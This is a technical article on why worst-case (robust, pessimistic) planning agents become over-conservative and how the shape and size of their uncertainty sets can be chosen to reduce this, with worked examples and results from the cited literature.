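# Over-conservatism in worst-case and pessimistic agents: how to set uncertainty sets and deferral rules

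## How planning for the worst case can end in doing nothing

A pessimistic agent is a program that makes decisions without knowing exactly how its environment works, and acts as if one of the less favourable plausible accounts of that environment were true. Researchers want such agents where mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine and robotics, and some AI safety researchers want them for advanced systems whose possible failures nobody can list in advance. But nearly every useful action goes badly under some account of the world, so an agent that considers enough of these accounts will refuse to act or will keep passing the decision to a human. An agent is over-conservative when it gives up more usefulness than the required level of safety requires.

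### The decision problem and the worst case

The standard model of a task that unfolds over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, rewards, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier events. Operations researchers developed MDPs in the late 1940s and 1950s for problems such as managing inventories, as Grand-Clément recounts in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026). In a shop, for example, the state is the number of units on the shelf, the action is the size of the next order, the reward is the day's profit, and the transition probabilities reflect uncertain customer demand.

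A policy is a rule for choosing actions, either from the current state alone or from the whole history. To compare policies one needs a single number for each, and the usual choice is the expected discounted return, or value:

$$V(\pi, m) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi, m}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here π is the policy, r_t is the reward at step t, and m is the model, a hypothesis about what follows each action, including the reward. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent as much as the same reward now. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance at each step that the process stops and gives no further reward.

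An agent that knew m could compute the best policy by routine methods. In practice it has records of past transitions, from which it can work out a single best estimate, the nominal model. Planning for that model alone is risky, because value depends on the transition probabilities in a complicated way, and a policy that does well under the estimate may do badly under a model close to it. Cautious methods therefore work with an uncertainty set U, the set of models that the agent treats as possible when it plans (some papers say "ambiguity set"). A simple one contains every model whose transition probabilities all lie within some distance ε of the nominal ones. The max-min objective is then

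$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{m \in U}\ V(\pi, m)$$

The inner minimum finds the model in U under which a given policy does worst. The outer maximum picks the policy whose worst result is highest. Textbooks often present this as a game against an imaginary opponent, "nature", who chooses the model.

Worst-case planning is attractive because it comes with a guarantee. If the uncertainty set U contains the true model, the policy's real value is at least its computed worst case, because that worst case is the minimum over all models in U. The guarantee no longer holds if U omits the true model, so designers have a reason to make U large. But each model they add can lower the computed worst case but never raise it.

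### Where the uncertainty set comes from

A robust Markov decision process (MDP) replaces the exact transition probabilities of an ordinary MDP with constraints on them. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) traces the field back to Markov chains with intervals in place of probabilities, and gives a small example with three unknown probabilities, each between 0.1 and 0.9. The designer either specifies such ranges directly or computes them from logged data. Much of this research assumes that the rewards are known and only the transitions are uncertain.

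A reinforcement learner ordinarily learns which actions are rewarded by trying them, but an offline learner has only a fixed dataset and cannot experiment. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) describes the offline learner's uncertainty set, U, as containing the plausible models that agree with the dataset on the states and actions it records. These models may differ widely on other states and actions, so the breadth of U depends on coverage, meaning how well the dataset samples the states and actions that a policy would use.

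Pessimism, which means valuing an action below its estimate because the estimate is uncertain, helps in this setting. Classic methods needed data that covered every policy the learner might consider. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, proved that a pessimistic learner can compete with any policy the data cover, provided the true model lies in the class it searches. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) attributes the gain to removing spurious correlation, as when an action looks best only because a few samples happened to turn out well.

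A pessimistic Bayesian agent builds its uncertainty set from its own beliefs. It starts with a prior probability for each model in a large class and updates these to posterior probabilities by Bayes' rule as data arrive. The agent that Cohen and Hutter define in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) takes the most probable models in order until their total posterior probability exceeds a chosen threshold β, then applies the max-min objective to this credible set. It can also defer a decision to a mentor, either a human or a trusted policy. Its models may depend on the entire history, so the theory does not require the world to be an MDP, but exact calculation is intractable except for very simple model classes.

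### An example with three models

Suppose an agent's posterior contains three models, A, B and C, and the agent can wait, take a modest action or take a bold one. Each entry below is a value, meaning an average over chance events within the model.

| | Model A (probability 0.50) | Model B (0.45) | Model C (0.05) | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Modest action | 4 | 4 | −1 | −1 | 3.75 |
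| Bold action | 10 | 6 | −20 | −20 | 6.7 |

With all three models in the uncertainty set, max-min selects waiting, because its worst case of 0 is better than the other actions' worst cases of −1 and −20. The bold action has the highest average value, 0.50 × 10 + 0.45 × 6 − 0.05 × 20 = 6.7. The loss from caution is the average value of the best policy minus that of the cautious one, which here is 6.7 − 0 = 6.7.

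Once model C is in the set, its probability doesn't affect the max-min choice, though leaving C out would reverse that choice. If C's probability rises while the ratio of A's probability to B's stays fixed, the bold action still beats waiting on average until C reaches about 29 per cent, and the modest action does so until C reaches 80 per cent. The size of the gains doesn't affect the choice either. Even if the modest action gained 4,000 under A and B, max-min would still reject it because of the possible loss of 1.

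Waiting also tends to lead to more waiting. When the agent waits, it receives 0, as all three models predicted. If the models also make the same predictions about everything else it observes, Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged, and the agent faces the same choice with the same beliefs at the next step.

Decision theorists encountered a cruder version of this problem earlier. In the decade after the mid-1940s, the max-min rule, then usually called "maximin", was the prevailing answer to choice under uncertainty. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, describes a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The flight might crash, so maximin forbids the Chicago job however unlikely the crash. By the same reasoning, nobody could ever cross a street.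 Harsanyi argued that the rule makes behaviour depend wholly on unlikely contingencies, regardless of how unlikely they are. The same problem later appeared in reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which Chris Gaskett found extreme pessimism more harmful than helpful.

Harsanyi's objection applies only partly to the max-min objective over U. The rule he criticized judges an action by its worst possible outcome, whereas the max-min objective uses the action's expected value under the worst model in U. Whether the agent refuses the flight therefore depends on which models U contains. Suppose the better job is worth 10 and death counts as a loss of a million. If every model in U puts the chance of a crash at one in ten million or less, the expected loss is at most 0.1 and the agent takes the flight. If we add one model that puts the chance at one in a thousand,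 the expected loss under that model is 1,000 and the agent stays in New York.

### Two causes of over-conservatism

Giving up a lot of average value for caution does not by itself prove that an agent is over-conservative. Suppose the designer of the three-model agent can tolerate a loss of 1 under the worst model. The modest action meets that requirement and gives up 6.7 − 3.75 = 2.95 in average value. Waiting gives up 6.7, and the extra 3.75 is lost for safety the designer didn't require. If the designer can tolerate no loss under any of the three models, only waiting qualifies, and the agent must give up 6.7 to meet the requirement.

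An agent can plan too cautiously because the method used to build its uncertainty set, U, makes the set larger than necessary. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) examines the common practice of setting U equal to a confidence region, a set drawn around the estimated transition probabilities so that it contains the true ones with, say, 90 per cent confidence. In one example, ten trials of an action gave three different results, which occurred three, two and five times. The standard inequality then gives the region a radius of about 1.05, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities and cannot exceed 2. A model with probabilities 0.8, 0.2 and 0 lies at distance 1.0 from the estimate, so it belongs to U. But it gives probability zero to a result that occurred five times, so the agent is planning against a model that the data have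 already ruled out.

Petrik and Russell also point out that confidence regions are more conservative than necessary because they protect all policies simultaneously. The agent will follow only one policy, so the guarantee needs to hold only for that one. Their method builds the set around the policy under consideration and obtains a tighter lower bound on its return with the same confidence, which reduces conservatism without requiring anyone to accept more risk.

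The other cause is a guarantee stronger than the task needs, which better statistics cannot fix. Ni and colleagues give the example of a repeated choice between two slot-machine arms. The first arm pays out half the time. The dataset contains no pulls of the second, so its payout rate could be anything from 0 to 1, and no statistical method can narrow that range without more data. An agent that must meet its guarantee at every rate in that range has to treat the second arm as worthless and pull the first one forever.

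Ni and colleagues tested a softer form of this caution, which subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each arm's estimated reward. With a large enough penalty, the agent stayed on the first arm for all 100 pulls, however good the second arm was. An agent that maximised average value under an approximate posterior tried the second arm briefly and then settled on the better of the two. It collected slightly less reward than the cautious agent when the second arm was worse and clearly more when it was better. Such results have encouraged others to drop pessimism from offline learning altogether. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) does so, citing evidence that pessimism may harm generalisation. However, the slot-machine test favours experimenting, because a wasted pull loses at most one of the 100 rewards and no pull can end the game.

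A designer can test which cause is responsible by keeping the guarantee fixed and looking for another policy that meets it and has a higher average value. No such policy exists in the three-model example with no tolerance for loss. The arithmetic there is exact and the data have not ruled out any model in U, so only the requirement that the policy avoid a loss under every model can be questioned.

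### When waiting is right and when it only looks safe

Sometimes that demand is reasonable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sets out four conditions under which the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, thinks maximin plausible:

- nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes;
- the decision-makers care little for gains above the minimum that maximin secures;
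- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes;
- the threats are realistic ones.

The three-model agent fails the first condition if its posterior is at all reliable. Whether it meets the third condition depends on what the −20 represents.

Suppose the loss is recoverable, the agent faces the same choice ten times, and a single bad result is enough to reveal model C. Acting boldly until something goes wrong then yields 100 under A, 60 under B and −20 under C, an average of 76. Max-min still selects waiting because the bold plan's worst case is −20, though caution seems to serve little purpose here.

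The calculation changes when the loss is irreversible. If the bold action destroys the equipment under model C, its payoff there has to include the loss of everything the agent could have earned afterwards. If that payoff is −200, the bold action averages −2.3, so even an agent that maximizes expected value declines it. Harsanyi held that, in general, maximin gives sensible advice only where expected value gives nearly the same advice. His argument is strongest when the size and probability of the loss can be estimated. It is weaker when the environment contains traps, which are situations an agent cannot leave, and the agent has no way of knowing where they are. Cohen and Hutter note that traps rule out any general bound on what an agent loses while it learns, since a single mistake may be permanent. Waiting is sensible in such environments if waiting is itself harmless.

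That proviso often fails. The encyclopedia retells a case from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which a lake seems to be dying and the authorities can add iron acetate or do nothing. One scientific opinion is that the iron will save the lake, a second is that the lake will recover anyway, and a third is that it will die regardless. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the side effects of the iron as −5. The worst case is therefore −17 for adding iron and −12 for doing nothing, so max-min favours doing nothing. On average, adding iron is better if the first opinion has a probability above 5/12. Suppose that probability is 90 per cent and the other two opinions have 5 per cent each. Max-min still favours doing nothing, which leaves a 95 per cent chance of a dead lake. Hansson accepts this as the truly precautionary choice, because iron could make matters worse. But it is strange to call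 a choice safe when it will probably let the lake die in order to avoid a 5 per cent chance of a dead lake with polluted water.

Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that strong precautionary rules in law forbid every option, including inaction, because every option carries risks. The max-min objective avoids this problem because it ranks the options and always returns one. However, its ranking reflects only the harms included in the models, and a designer can easily assign waiting a value of zero by convention. Suppose the true value of waiting under model C is −2, perhaps because a fault goes unrepaired. Once the model includes this harm, max-min selects the modest action, whose worst case is −1. A designer therefore has to estimate the value of the fallback (whatever the agent does when it does not act on its own plan) under each model, as carefully as for any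 other action.

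## Choosing the shape of the uncertainty set

In the three-model example, the agent planned against a short list of complete models. A realistic task may have thousands of uncertain transition probabilities, and a designer usually begins with a range of plausible values for each one. The designer must then decide which of those values can be true at the same time. Most robust planners assume that any combination is possible. This makes the calculation fast, but it can lead an agent to refuse a task that would go well under every model the designer believes in.

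### False worst cases

A drone makes a delivery and flies home. The outward leg takes 10 + 5w minutes and the return leg takes 10 − 5w, where w is the strength of a steady wind, an unknown number between −1 and 1. The wind slows one leg by as much as it speeds up the other, so the trip always takes 20 minutes. If the designer records only that each leg takes between 5 and 15 minutes, the worst case becomes 30 minutes, which would require w to be 1 on the way out and −1 on the way back. An agent that plans for this worst case and has a 25-minute limit never takes off.

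Measuring w more precisely reduces the error only gradually. If the designer learns that w lies between −c and c, the predicted worst case is 20 + 10c minutes. The agent leaves only once c is 0.5 or less, so it has to halve its uncertainty about a quantity that doesn't affect the length of the trip. The error also grows with the number of legs. Ten such trips in the same wind take 200 minutes, but the predicted worst case is 300.

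The worst-case guarantee still holds because the independent ranges include every real wind along with many impossible combinations. However, the agent is less useful, and any harm that follows from staying on the ground also counts against this choice of set.

Robots that move among people have a related problem, which Trautman and Krause (2010) called the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*. A robot crossing a crowd predicts where each pedestrian might go and looks for a path that avoids them all. If it predicts each person separately, the areas they might occupy soon cover the whole floor, and the robot finds no safe path, so it stops or makes needless detours. Trautman and Krause argued that predicting each person more accurately would not be enough, because in a dense crowd even perfect predictions of individual paths may leave no gap wide enough for the robot. People get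 through because others make way for them, and a model that treats each pedestrian's path as independent of the robot's leaves this out. Trautman and Krause's planner instead predicted the paths of the robot and the pedestrians jointly.

Trautman and other colleagues later tested the idea in a busy cafeteria. In their 2013 results, a planner with no model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as one with such a model, so here the independence assumption reduced safety as well as usefulness. But the joint model can also be unsafe, because a robot that relies on people to step aside may hit someone who is looking at a phone. A careful designer would therefore keep some models in which a pedestrian does not yield.

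### Why planners assume independence

The reason lies in how computers solve MDPs. When the model is known, the best achievable value v(s) from each state s satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$v(s) = \max_a \left[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \right]$$

The value of a state is the reward for the best action now plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. Dynamic programming solves this equation by starting from any guess at the values, computing the right-hand side for every state, and using the results as the next guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor γ, so with γ = 0.9, about 22 rounds are enough to cut the error to a tenth.

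The robust Bellman equation adds a minimum:

$$v(s) = \max_a \left[ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in U(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, v(s') \right]$$

Here U(s,a) contains the probability distributions over next states that the designer considers possible after action a in state s. The extra step often takes little computation. Suilen and colleagues give a short procedure for the case where each probability has a lower and an upper bound. It starts every next state at its lower bound, then assigns the remaining probability to the least valuable states first, up to their upper bounds. Suppose three next states are worth 0, 5 and 10 and have the ranges 0.1–0.5, 0.2–0.6 and 0.2–0.6. The lower bounds add up to 0.5. Of the remaining 0.5, the procedure assigns 0.4 to the state worth 0 and 0.1 to the state worth 5, which gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a worst-case value of 3.5.

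This calculation finds the worst distribution separately for each state and action, and together these distributions make up one complete model. The computed value is the true worst case if the uncertainty set contains that model; otherwise it is too low, or correct only by coincidence. For the drone, this procedure combines a wind of 1 on one leg with a wind of −1 on the other.

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) showed that for general uncertainty sets, with no independence assumed, even finding the worst case of a fixed policy is NP-hard, so no method can do it quickly in every instance unless P = NP. The best policy may also need to remember what happened earlier, because when the same unknown affects several states, earlier events are evidence about later ones. For example, an agent can learn about the wind on the outward flight and use that on the return.

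### Kinds of independence

An uncertainty set is called rectangular when it contains every combination of separate local choices, just as a rectangle contains every combination of its horizontal and vertical coordinates. In a set that is rectangular by state and action, nature (the imaginary opponent) picks a distribution for each state–action pair independently of the others. At least one optimal policy is then deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. Suilen and colleagues also report Garud Iyengar's result that the worst case is the same whether nature must choose once for all time or may choose again at every visit. An agent that plans with such a set is therefore protected against a world that keeps changing, but it gives up some performance for this protection even if the world is fixed.

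In a set that is rectangular by state, nature chooses the transition probabilities separately for each state, but those of different actions within a state may be linked. Suilen and colleagues give an example with two actions and one unknown probability x between 0.1 and 0.9. Action a leads to a reward of 50 with probability x and otherwise to 100. Action b leads to 100 with probability x and otherwise to 50. If nature can pick x after seeing the action, it picks 0.9 against a and 0.1 against b, and the agent can secure only 55 on average. If nature has to pick x first, the agent can toss a coin between the actions and average 75 whatever x is, though a deterministic policy still secures only 55. Modelling the link between the actions therefore raises the guaranteed average reward by 20, but only if the agent randomises.

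Many designers would rather not randomise. In *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty*, Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) point out that a hospital that chose treatments at random would face problems of acceptance and liability. Pedestrians would also struggle to predict a car that behaved differently in identical situations.

Factor models link different states. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, write every transition distribution as a weighted average of a small number of shared distributions, the factors:

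$$P(\cdot \mid s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} u^i_{sa}\, w^i$$

The weights u are known, non-negative and sum to 1. The factors w are uncertain, and each can take any value in its own set, regardless of the values of the others. For example, genes or demographic traits may affect how a disease progresses from every stage, so if progression from one stage is faster than expected, it is probably faster from others too.

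The following table applies to convex sets, which contain every mixture of any two of their models. Without convexity, the problem can be NP-hard even for rectangular sets.

| Type of set | Nature chooses separately for each | Is some optimal policy deterministic? | Finding a policy's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangular by state and action | State–action pair | Yes | Fast |
| Rectangular by state | State | Not always | Fast |
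| Shared factors | Factor | Yes, if rewards do not depend on the next state | Fast, under the same condition |
| General | (one choice of a whole model) | Not always, and it may need a memory | NP-hard |

### What factor models gain

Goyal and Grand-Clement proved that a factor model can be solved in polynomial time, and compared it with sets rectangular by state on two small tasks. One was deciding when to repair a deteriorating machine, with ten states and two actions. The other was choosing among three drug doses for a patient who could be in one of five states of health or dead. They scaled the results so that the best policy for the nominal model earns 100 when that model is correct. The figures below are for the widest sets they tried, in which each probability could differ from its nominal value by at most 0.09.

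| Task and type of set | Worst case of the nominal policy | Worst case of the robust policy | Robust policy under the nominal model | Robust policy, average over random models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, factors | 90.04 | 90.04 | 100.00 | 97.55 |
| Machine, by state | 85.46 | 86.62 | 97.81 | 95.79 |
| Patient, factors | 35.63 | 36.56 | 92.92 | 73.77 |
| Patient, by state | 31.51 | 38.69 | 89.56 | 64.94 |

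The last column shows average performance across 10,000 models drawn at random around the nominal one, with every transition disturbed independently. The policies from the factor sets did better on both tasks, and Goyal and Grand-Clement concluded that factor sets are less conservative.

The results only partly support that conclusion. On the machine task, the robust policy for the factor set was identical to the nominal policy, so its advantage came from ignoring the uncertainty. On the patient task, the factor policy lost 7.08 points under the nominal model and raised its worst case by 0.93. The policy for the state-rectangular set lost 10.44 points and raised its worst case by 7.18, which is far more protection for each point lost. The two worst cases are also not directly comparable, because the sets limited total deviation in different ways and the state-rectangular set did not contain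 the factor set.

A later theorem casts more doubt on the explanation. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, asked which sets allow dynamic programming to find the worst case of every policy. A set passes their test if, for any rewards and any values of the next states, a single model in the set is the worst one in every state. The drone's set fails because a wind of 1 is worst for the outward leg and a wind of −1 is worst for the return. They proved that among closed convex sets, only those rectangular by state, or by state and action, pass the test.

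In a factor model, the same version of each factor is worst for every state if the reward depends on the current state and action but not on the next state. Under this condition, a factor is bad to the extent that it puts probability on next states of low value, and the ranking of next states by value is the same wherever the agent is now. If the reward also depends on the next state, a change to a factor may raise the value of one state and lower the value of another, so no single version may be worst for all states.

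But if the same factors are worst for every state, linking the states has no benefit, because letting the factors differ between states would not change the worst case. Grand-Clément and colleagues proved that under the condition, each policy has the same worst case over the factor set as over the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The two tasks in the table meet the condition, so the better averages there must come from the range of distributions that the factor set allows at each state and action. A suitably chosen rectangular set would have done equally well.

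As a rough rule, a link is worth modelling when the shared unknown hurts in one place and helps in another, as the wind does, because the link then rules out false worst cases. If humidity raises the failure rate of every component, the worst case is high humidity everywhere, and an agent that treats the components separately reaches the same answer. An ordinary factor model cannot represent a link with opposite effects, because this would require two factors to move together in opposite directions, and the model's factors must move separately.

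### Limiting how many parameters deviate

Another remedy, which Mannor, Mebel and Xu named "Lightning Does Not Strike Twice", keeps the separate ranges but limits how many deviations the same model can contain. The designer chooses a budget k, and the parameters of at most k states, or in some versions k state–action pairs, can differ from their nominal values. If only one leg of the drone's trip can deviate from 10 minutes, the worst case is 15 + 10 = 25 minutes, and the agent can just meet its limit.

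The budget assumes that problems are few and unrelated. This is reasonable for machines that break down independently, but not for wind, which changes the flight time of both legs. With w = 0.4 the legs take 12 and 8 minutes, so a set with a budget of 1 doesn't contain the true model. The drone still gets home on time, but the general guarantee no longer applies, and the drone would be late if a common cause delayed both legs. Of the remedies discussed here, a budget is the most likely to sacrifice safety for usefulness without anyone noticing.

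Wu and colleagues report mixed computational results. If only the rewards are uncertain, a computer can find the best randomised policy efficiently. Dynamic programming also works when both the agent and nature can respond to what has happened so far. In that case, if the agent can observe the deviations, it can count them and plan with more confidence once the budget is used up. If transition probabilities are uncertain and nature must commit in advance, even finding the worst case of a given policy is NP-hard.

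The best deterministic policy is even harder to find. Wu and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard even when there are two time steps and only one final reward may deviate. For this case they found a fast method that guarantees close to a fifth of the best possible worst-case reward. With longer horizons and larger budgets, no fast method can guarantee any fixed fraction unless P = NP. Solving the randomised problem and then removing the randomness can lose the whole guarantee. Suppose two actions lead to different final rewards of 1, and either reward, but not both, may turn out to be 0. Choosing between them by coin toss guarantees an average of one half, but always choosing the same action guarantees nothing.

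### Building the set from known links

Sometimes the designer knows how the transition probabilities depend on shared unknowns. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) uses this knowledge to get tighter sets from the same data. In one of its test problems, a Mars rover receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, a command gets through with probability v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where the weights v₁ and v₂ are known for that position and θ₁ and θ₂ are the channels' unknown reliabilities.

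The method first computes an ordinary confidence interval for each transition probability from logged data. Each interval constrains θ₁ and θ₂, and the pairs that satisfy all the constraints form a region that contains the true reliabilities with high confidence. Observations at one position can therefore narrow the range of possible probabilities at another, including positions with little or no data.

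Planning exactly against the linked set remains NP-hard, so Schnitzer and colleagues enlarge it to a rectangular one. In their tightest version, the worst case can use a different point in the region for each state and action. A second version, which takes less computation, finds the lowest and highest value of each probability over the region and plans with these intervals. The third takes the least computation and encloses the region in a box, with one range per unknown. All three preserve the statistical guarantee.

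The comparison used sets built from 100,000 simulated runs, at 99.9 per cent confidence. For the smallest rover problem, which has about 190,000 states, the ordinary intervals showed only that the best policy would succeed with a probability between 0 and 0.797. The new intervals narrowed this to between 0.488 and 0.515. The calculation took 92 seconds with the ordinary intervals and 115 with the new ones, while the tightest version did not finish within two hours. With the same data and confidence level, an operator who required at least a 40 per cent chance of success would have had to reject the mission using the ordinary intervals but could have approved it using the new ones.

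The gain depends on the problem. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the range narrowed from 0.670–0.814 to 0.719–0.767. In a large betting problem with 185,209 distinct expressions for the transition probabilities, computing the new intervals took more than two hours, compared with 21 seconds for ordinary intervals. The box can be worse than using no links, because it discards the relations between the unknowns. In one task it widened the range of expected reward from 38.4–49.3 to 16.6–5,422.

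All three versions are rectangular, so they share the drone's basic problem. Without wind data, the worst case can still combine w = 1 on one leg with w = −1 on the other, and the prediction remains 30 minutes. The method helps by using data from one leg to narrow the range for the other. Suppose records show that the outward leg takes between 10 and 12 minutes, but there are none for the return. With separate ranges, the worst case is 12 + 15 = 27 minutes, and the agent stays at home. If the legs are linked through w, the records imply that w is between 0 and 0.4, so the return takes between 8 and 10 minutes. The worst case falls to 22 minutes, and the agent leaves.

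The guarantee depends on the links being correct, because if they are wrong, the set may exclude the true model. Schnitzer and colleagues note that the constraints may also contradict each other and leave the region empty. At 99.9 per cent confidence, this happens with a probability of at most 0.1 per cent when the links are right, so an empty region is strong evidence that they are wrong, and the agent can return to ordinary intervals. However, wrong links can also produce a region that is small, plausible and misplaced, and the calculation would not reveal this.

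### Checking a refusal against whole models

A designer can also check after planning whether the worst case is possible. Robust dynamic programming computes the worst distribution at each state and action, and together these form the model behind the agent's refusal. If that model respects the known links, the worst case is possible, by the same reasoning as in Grand-Clément and colleagues' proof. If it requires the wind to blow both ways at once, the agent may be refusing because of something that cannot happen.

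The next step is to compute the rejected plan's value under a list of complete models that all respect the links. This takes one ordinary calculation per model. For the drone, the plan to fly takes 20 minutes whether w is −1, 0 or 1. The list can also serve as the uncertainty set, as in the three-model example. Suilen and colleagues call such a problem a multi-environment MDP. No impossible combinations arise, because one complete model is fixed at the start. But the best policy is hard to find in general, since it may need to remember the past and randomise. The agent also has no guarantee against a model that the designer left off the list.

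## Choosing the size of the uncertainty set

The shape of an uncertainty set determines which probabilities can be wrong together, and its size determines how wrong they can be. Most designers set the size by choosing a confidence level and using a formula to convert the number of observations into a radius. The usual formula gives a much larger set than the confidence level requires, and even a slightly larger set can make an agent refuse when it would otherwise act.

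### The standard radius

Suppose a dataset records n trials of an action in some state. The nominal probability of each next state is the share of the n trials that ended there. The designer then draws an L1 ball around this estimate. The ball contains every distribution whose L1 distance from the estimate, the sum of the absolute differences, is at most a radius ψ. Petrik and Russell give the usual radius, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

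$$\psi = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\ln\frac{S A\, 2^S}{\delta}}$$

Here S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and 1 − δ is the confidence that all S × A balls contain the true distributions. The term 2^S comes from counting groups of next states in the proof. The L1 distance between two distributions is twice the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one group. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error for one group, and the proof adds up these chances over about 2^S groups and over every state and action. The total is a valid upper limit on the chance of any large error, but it is loose because many of the errors occur together.

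With 10 states, 4 actions and 95 per cent confidence, the fraction inside the logarithm is 40 × 1,024 / 0.05 = 819,200, and its logarithm is 13.6. The radius is therefore about 0.52 at n = 100 and 0.052 at n = 10,000. Nature can move probability equal to half the radius to the worst next state, because moved probability counts twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives. That is 0.26 after 100 trials and 0.026 after 10,000.

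For example, a machine might earn 1 per step until it breaks and nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is worth 10 if it never breaks. After 100 trials without a break, the ball still contains a model in which the machine breaks with probability 0.26 at every step, even though such a machine would survive 100 trials less than once in ten trillion attempts. The worst-case value is then 1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.74), or about 3. After 10,000 trials without a break, it is 8.1.

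Accepting a lower confidence level barely shrinks the radius. Of the 13.6 in the formula, 6.9 comes from the groups of next states, 3.7 from the 40 pairs of states and actions, and only 3.0 from the confidence level. At n = 100, cutting the confidence to 50 per cent reduces the radius from 0.52 to 0.48, and raising it to 99.9 per cent increases the radius to 0.59. The number of states matters more, since with 100 states the radius is 1.25 at the same n. To keep the radius constant as the number of states grows, the total dataset must grow roughly with the square of that number.

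A better inequality helps more. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) describes exact binomial intervals, which treat each next state as a success or a failure and bound its probability directly. For the machine, dividing the 5 per cent error equally among all 400 transitions bounds the failure rate between 0 and about 0.09. The worst-case value rises from 3 to about 5.5 with the same data and confidence. Knowing more about the task can also help. Petrik and Russell show that if the designer knows in advance how the states rank by value, S can replace 2^S in the formula, which cuts the radius at n = 100 to 0.42.

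The formula is undefined at n = 0, where *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* uses the set of all possible distributions, including the one that sends the agent to the worst state with certainty. In the 10-state example, the radius exceeds 2, the largest possible L1 distance, until n reaches 7, so the first six trials don't narrow the set at all. For their experiments, Petrik and Russell shrank the Hoeffding sets by assuming that any transition missing from the data is impossible. This would be dangerous for the machine, because it would rule out failure altogether, and a machine that fails 3 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 100 trials without failing.

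### A valid bound without the true model

Petrik and Russell showed that the worst-case guarantee can hold even if the uncertainty set does not contain the true model. Let v̂ be the value function that the robust planner computes for its chosen policy, and let p* be the true distribution over next states. The planner's promise is valid if, for every state s and the action a that the policy takes there,

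$$\min_{p \in U(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\hat v(s') \;\le\; \sum_{s'} p^*(s')\,\hat v(s')$$

If this condition holds, no step of the calculation overestimates the value of what comes next, so the total cannot be an overestimate either. A confidence region guarantees the inequality for every possible value function at once, but the planner needs it only for v̂.

In the earlier example of ten trials, three results occurred three, two and five times. Here their values are 0, 0 and 1. If all distributions were equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability that the third result's true chance is at least 0.224 is 29/30. In this three-state problem with one action, each state needs that level for 90 per cent confidence overall. The uncertainty set can therefore consist of a single distribution, such as 0.5, 0.276 and 0.224. This is almost certainly not the true distribution, but 0.224 is still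 a valid lower bound at the required confidence. The Hoeffding ball has a radius of about 1.05, so it includes distributions in which the third result has no probability, and its lower bound is 0.

The single distribution works only for these values. If the first result were the valuable one, the same set would promise 0.5 for something that happened in three trials out of ten. The right set thus depends on the value function, which in turn depends on the set. Petrik and Russell's method, RSVF ("robustification with sensible value functions"), deals with this circularity by repeated correction:

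1. Draw many possible models from the posterior.
2. Start a list of value functions with a first guess, such as the values under the average model.
3. For each value function on the list, and for each state and action, compute the expected value of the next state under every draw. Set a floor that all but a share δ/(SA) of the draws reach.
4. For each state and action, find the smallest L1 ball that contains, for every value function on the list, at least one distribution at or below its floor. The centre of the ball can move.
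5. Plan against these balls, which gives a new policy and a new value function.
6. Compute the floors for the new value function. If every ball meets them, stop. Otherwise, add the function to the list and return to step 3.

The loop may never end, in which case the designer can stop it and use a credible ball wherever the test still fails. This is the smallest ball around the posterior mean that holds the required posterior probability. The number of draws also matters. Petrik and Russell used 1,000 for each state and action and assumed the sampling error was negligible. But with 10 states, 4 actions and 95 per cent confidence, the permitted share is 0.125 per cent, so the floor would depend on the one or two lowest draws.

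The first test of RSVF used a single transition to five states worth 1 to 5, with 200 simulated datasets of each size. At 95 per cent confidence, the lower bound from a method that is no more cautious than necessary should exceed the true value about 5 per cent of the time. RSVF's bound did so, while the bounds from the Hoeffding and credible balls never exceeded the true value. RSVF's bounds were also the tightest of the three. Planning with the average model gave estimates even closer to the true values but no meaningful protection.

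On RiverSwim, a small standard test problem, the credible balls were only slightly better than Hoeffding's because the prior carried little information, and RSVF was clearly better than both. An earlier version of the work, *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel and Petrik, 2018), also tested the control of an invasive species, where RSVF's bounds were tighter than those of the credible balls by almost a factor of two. In both full problems every robust method had a violation rate of zero, so even RSVF was more cautious than the confidence level required. Russel and Petrik attribute this caution to adding up error probabilities across states, the approximate construction of the balls, and rectangularity.

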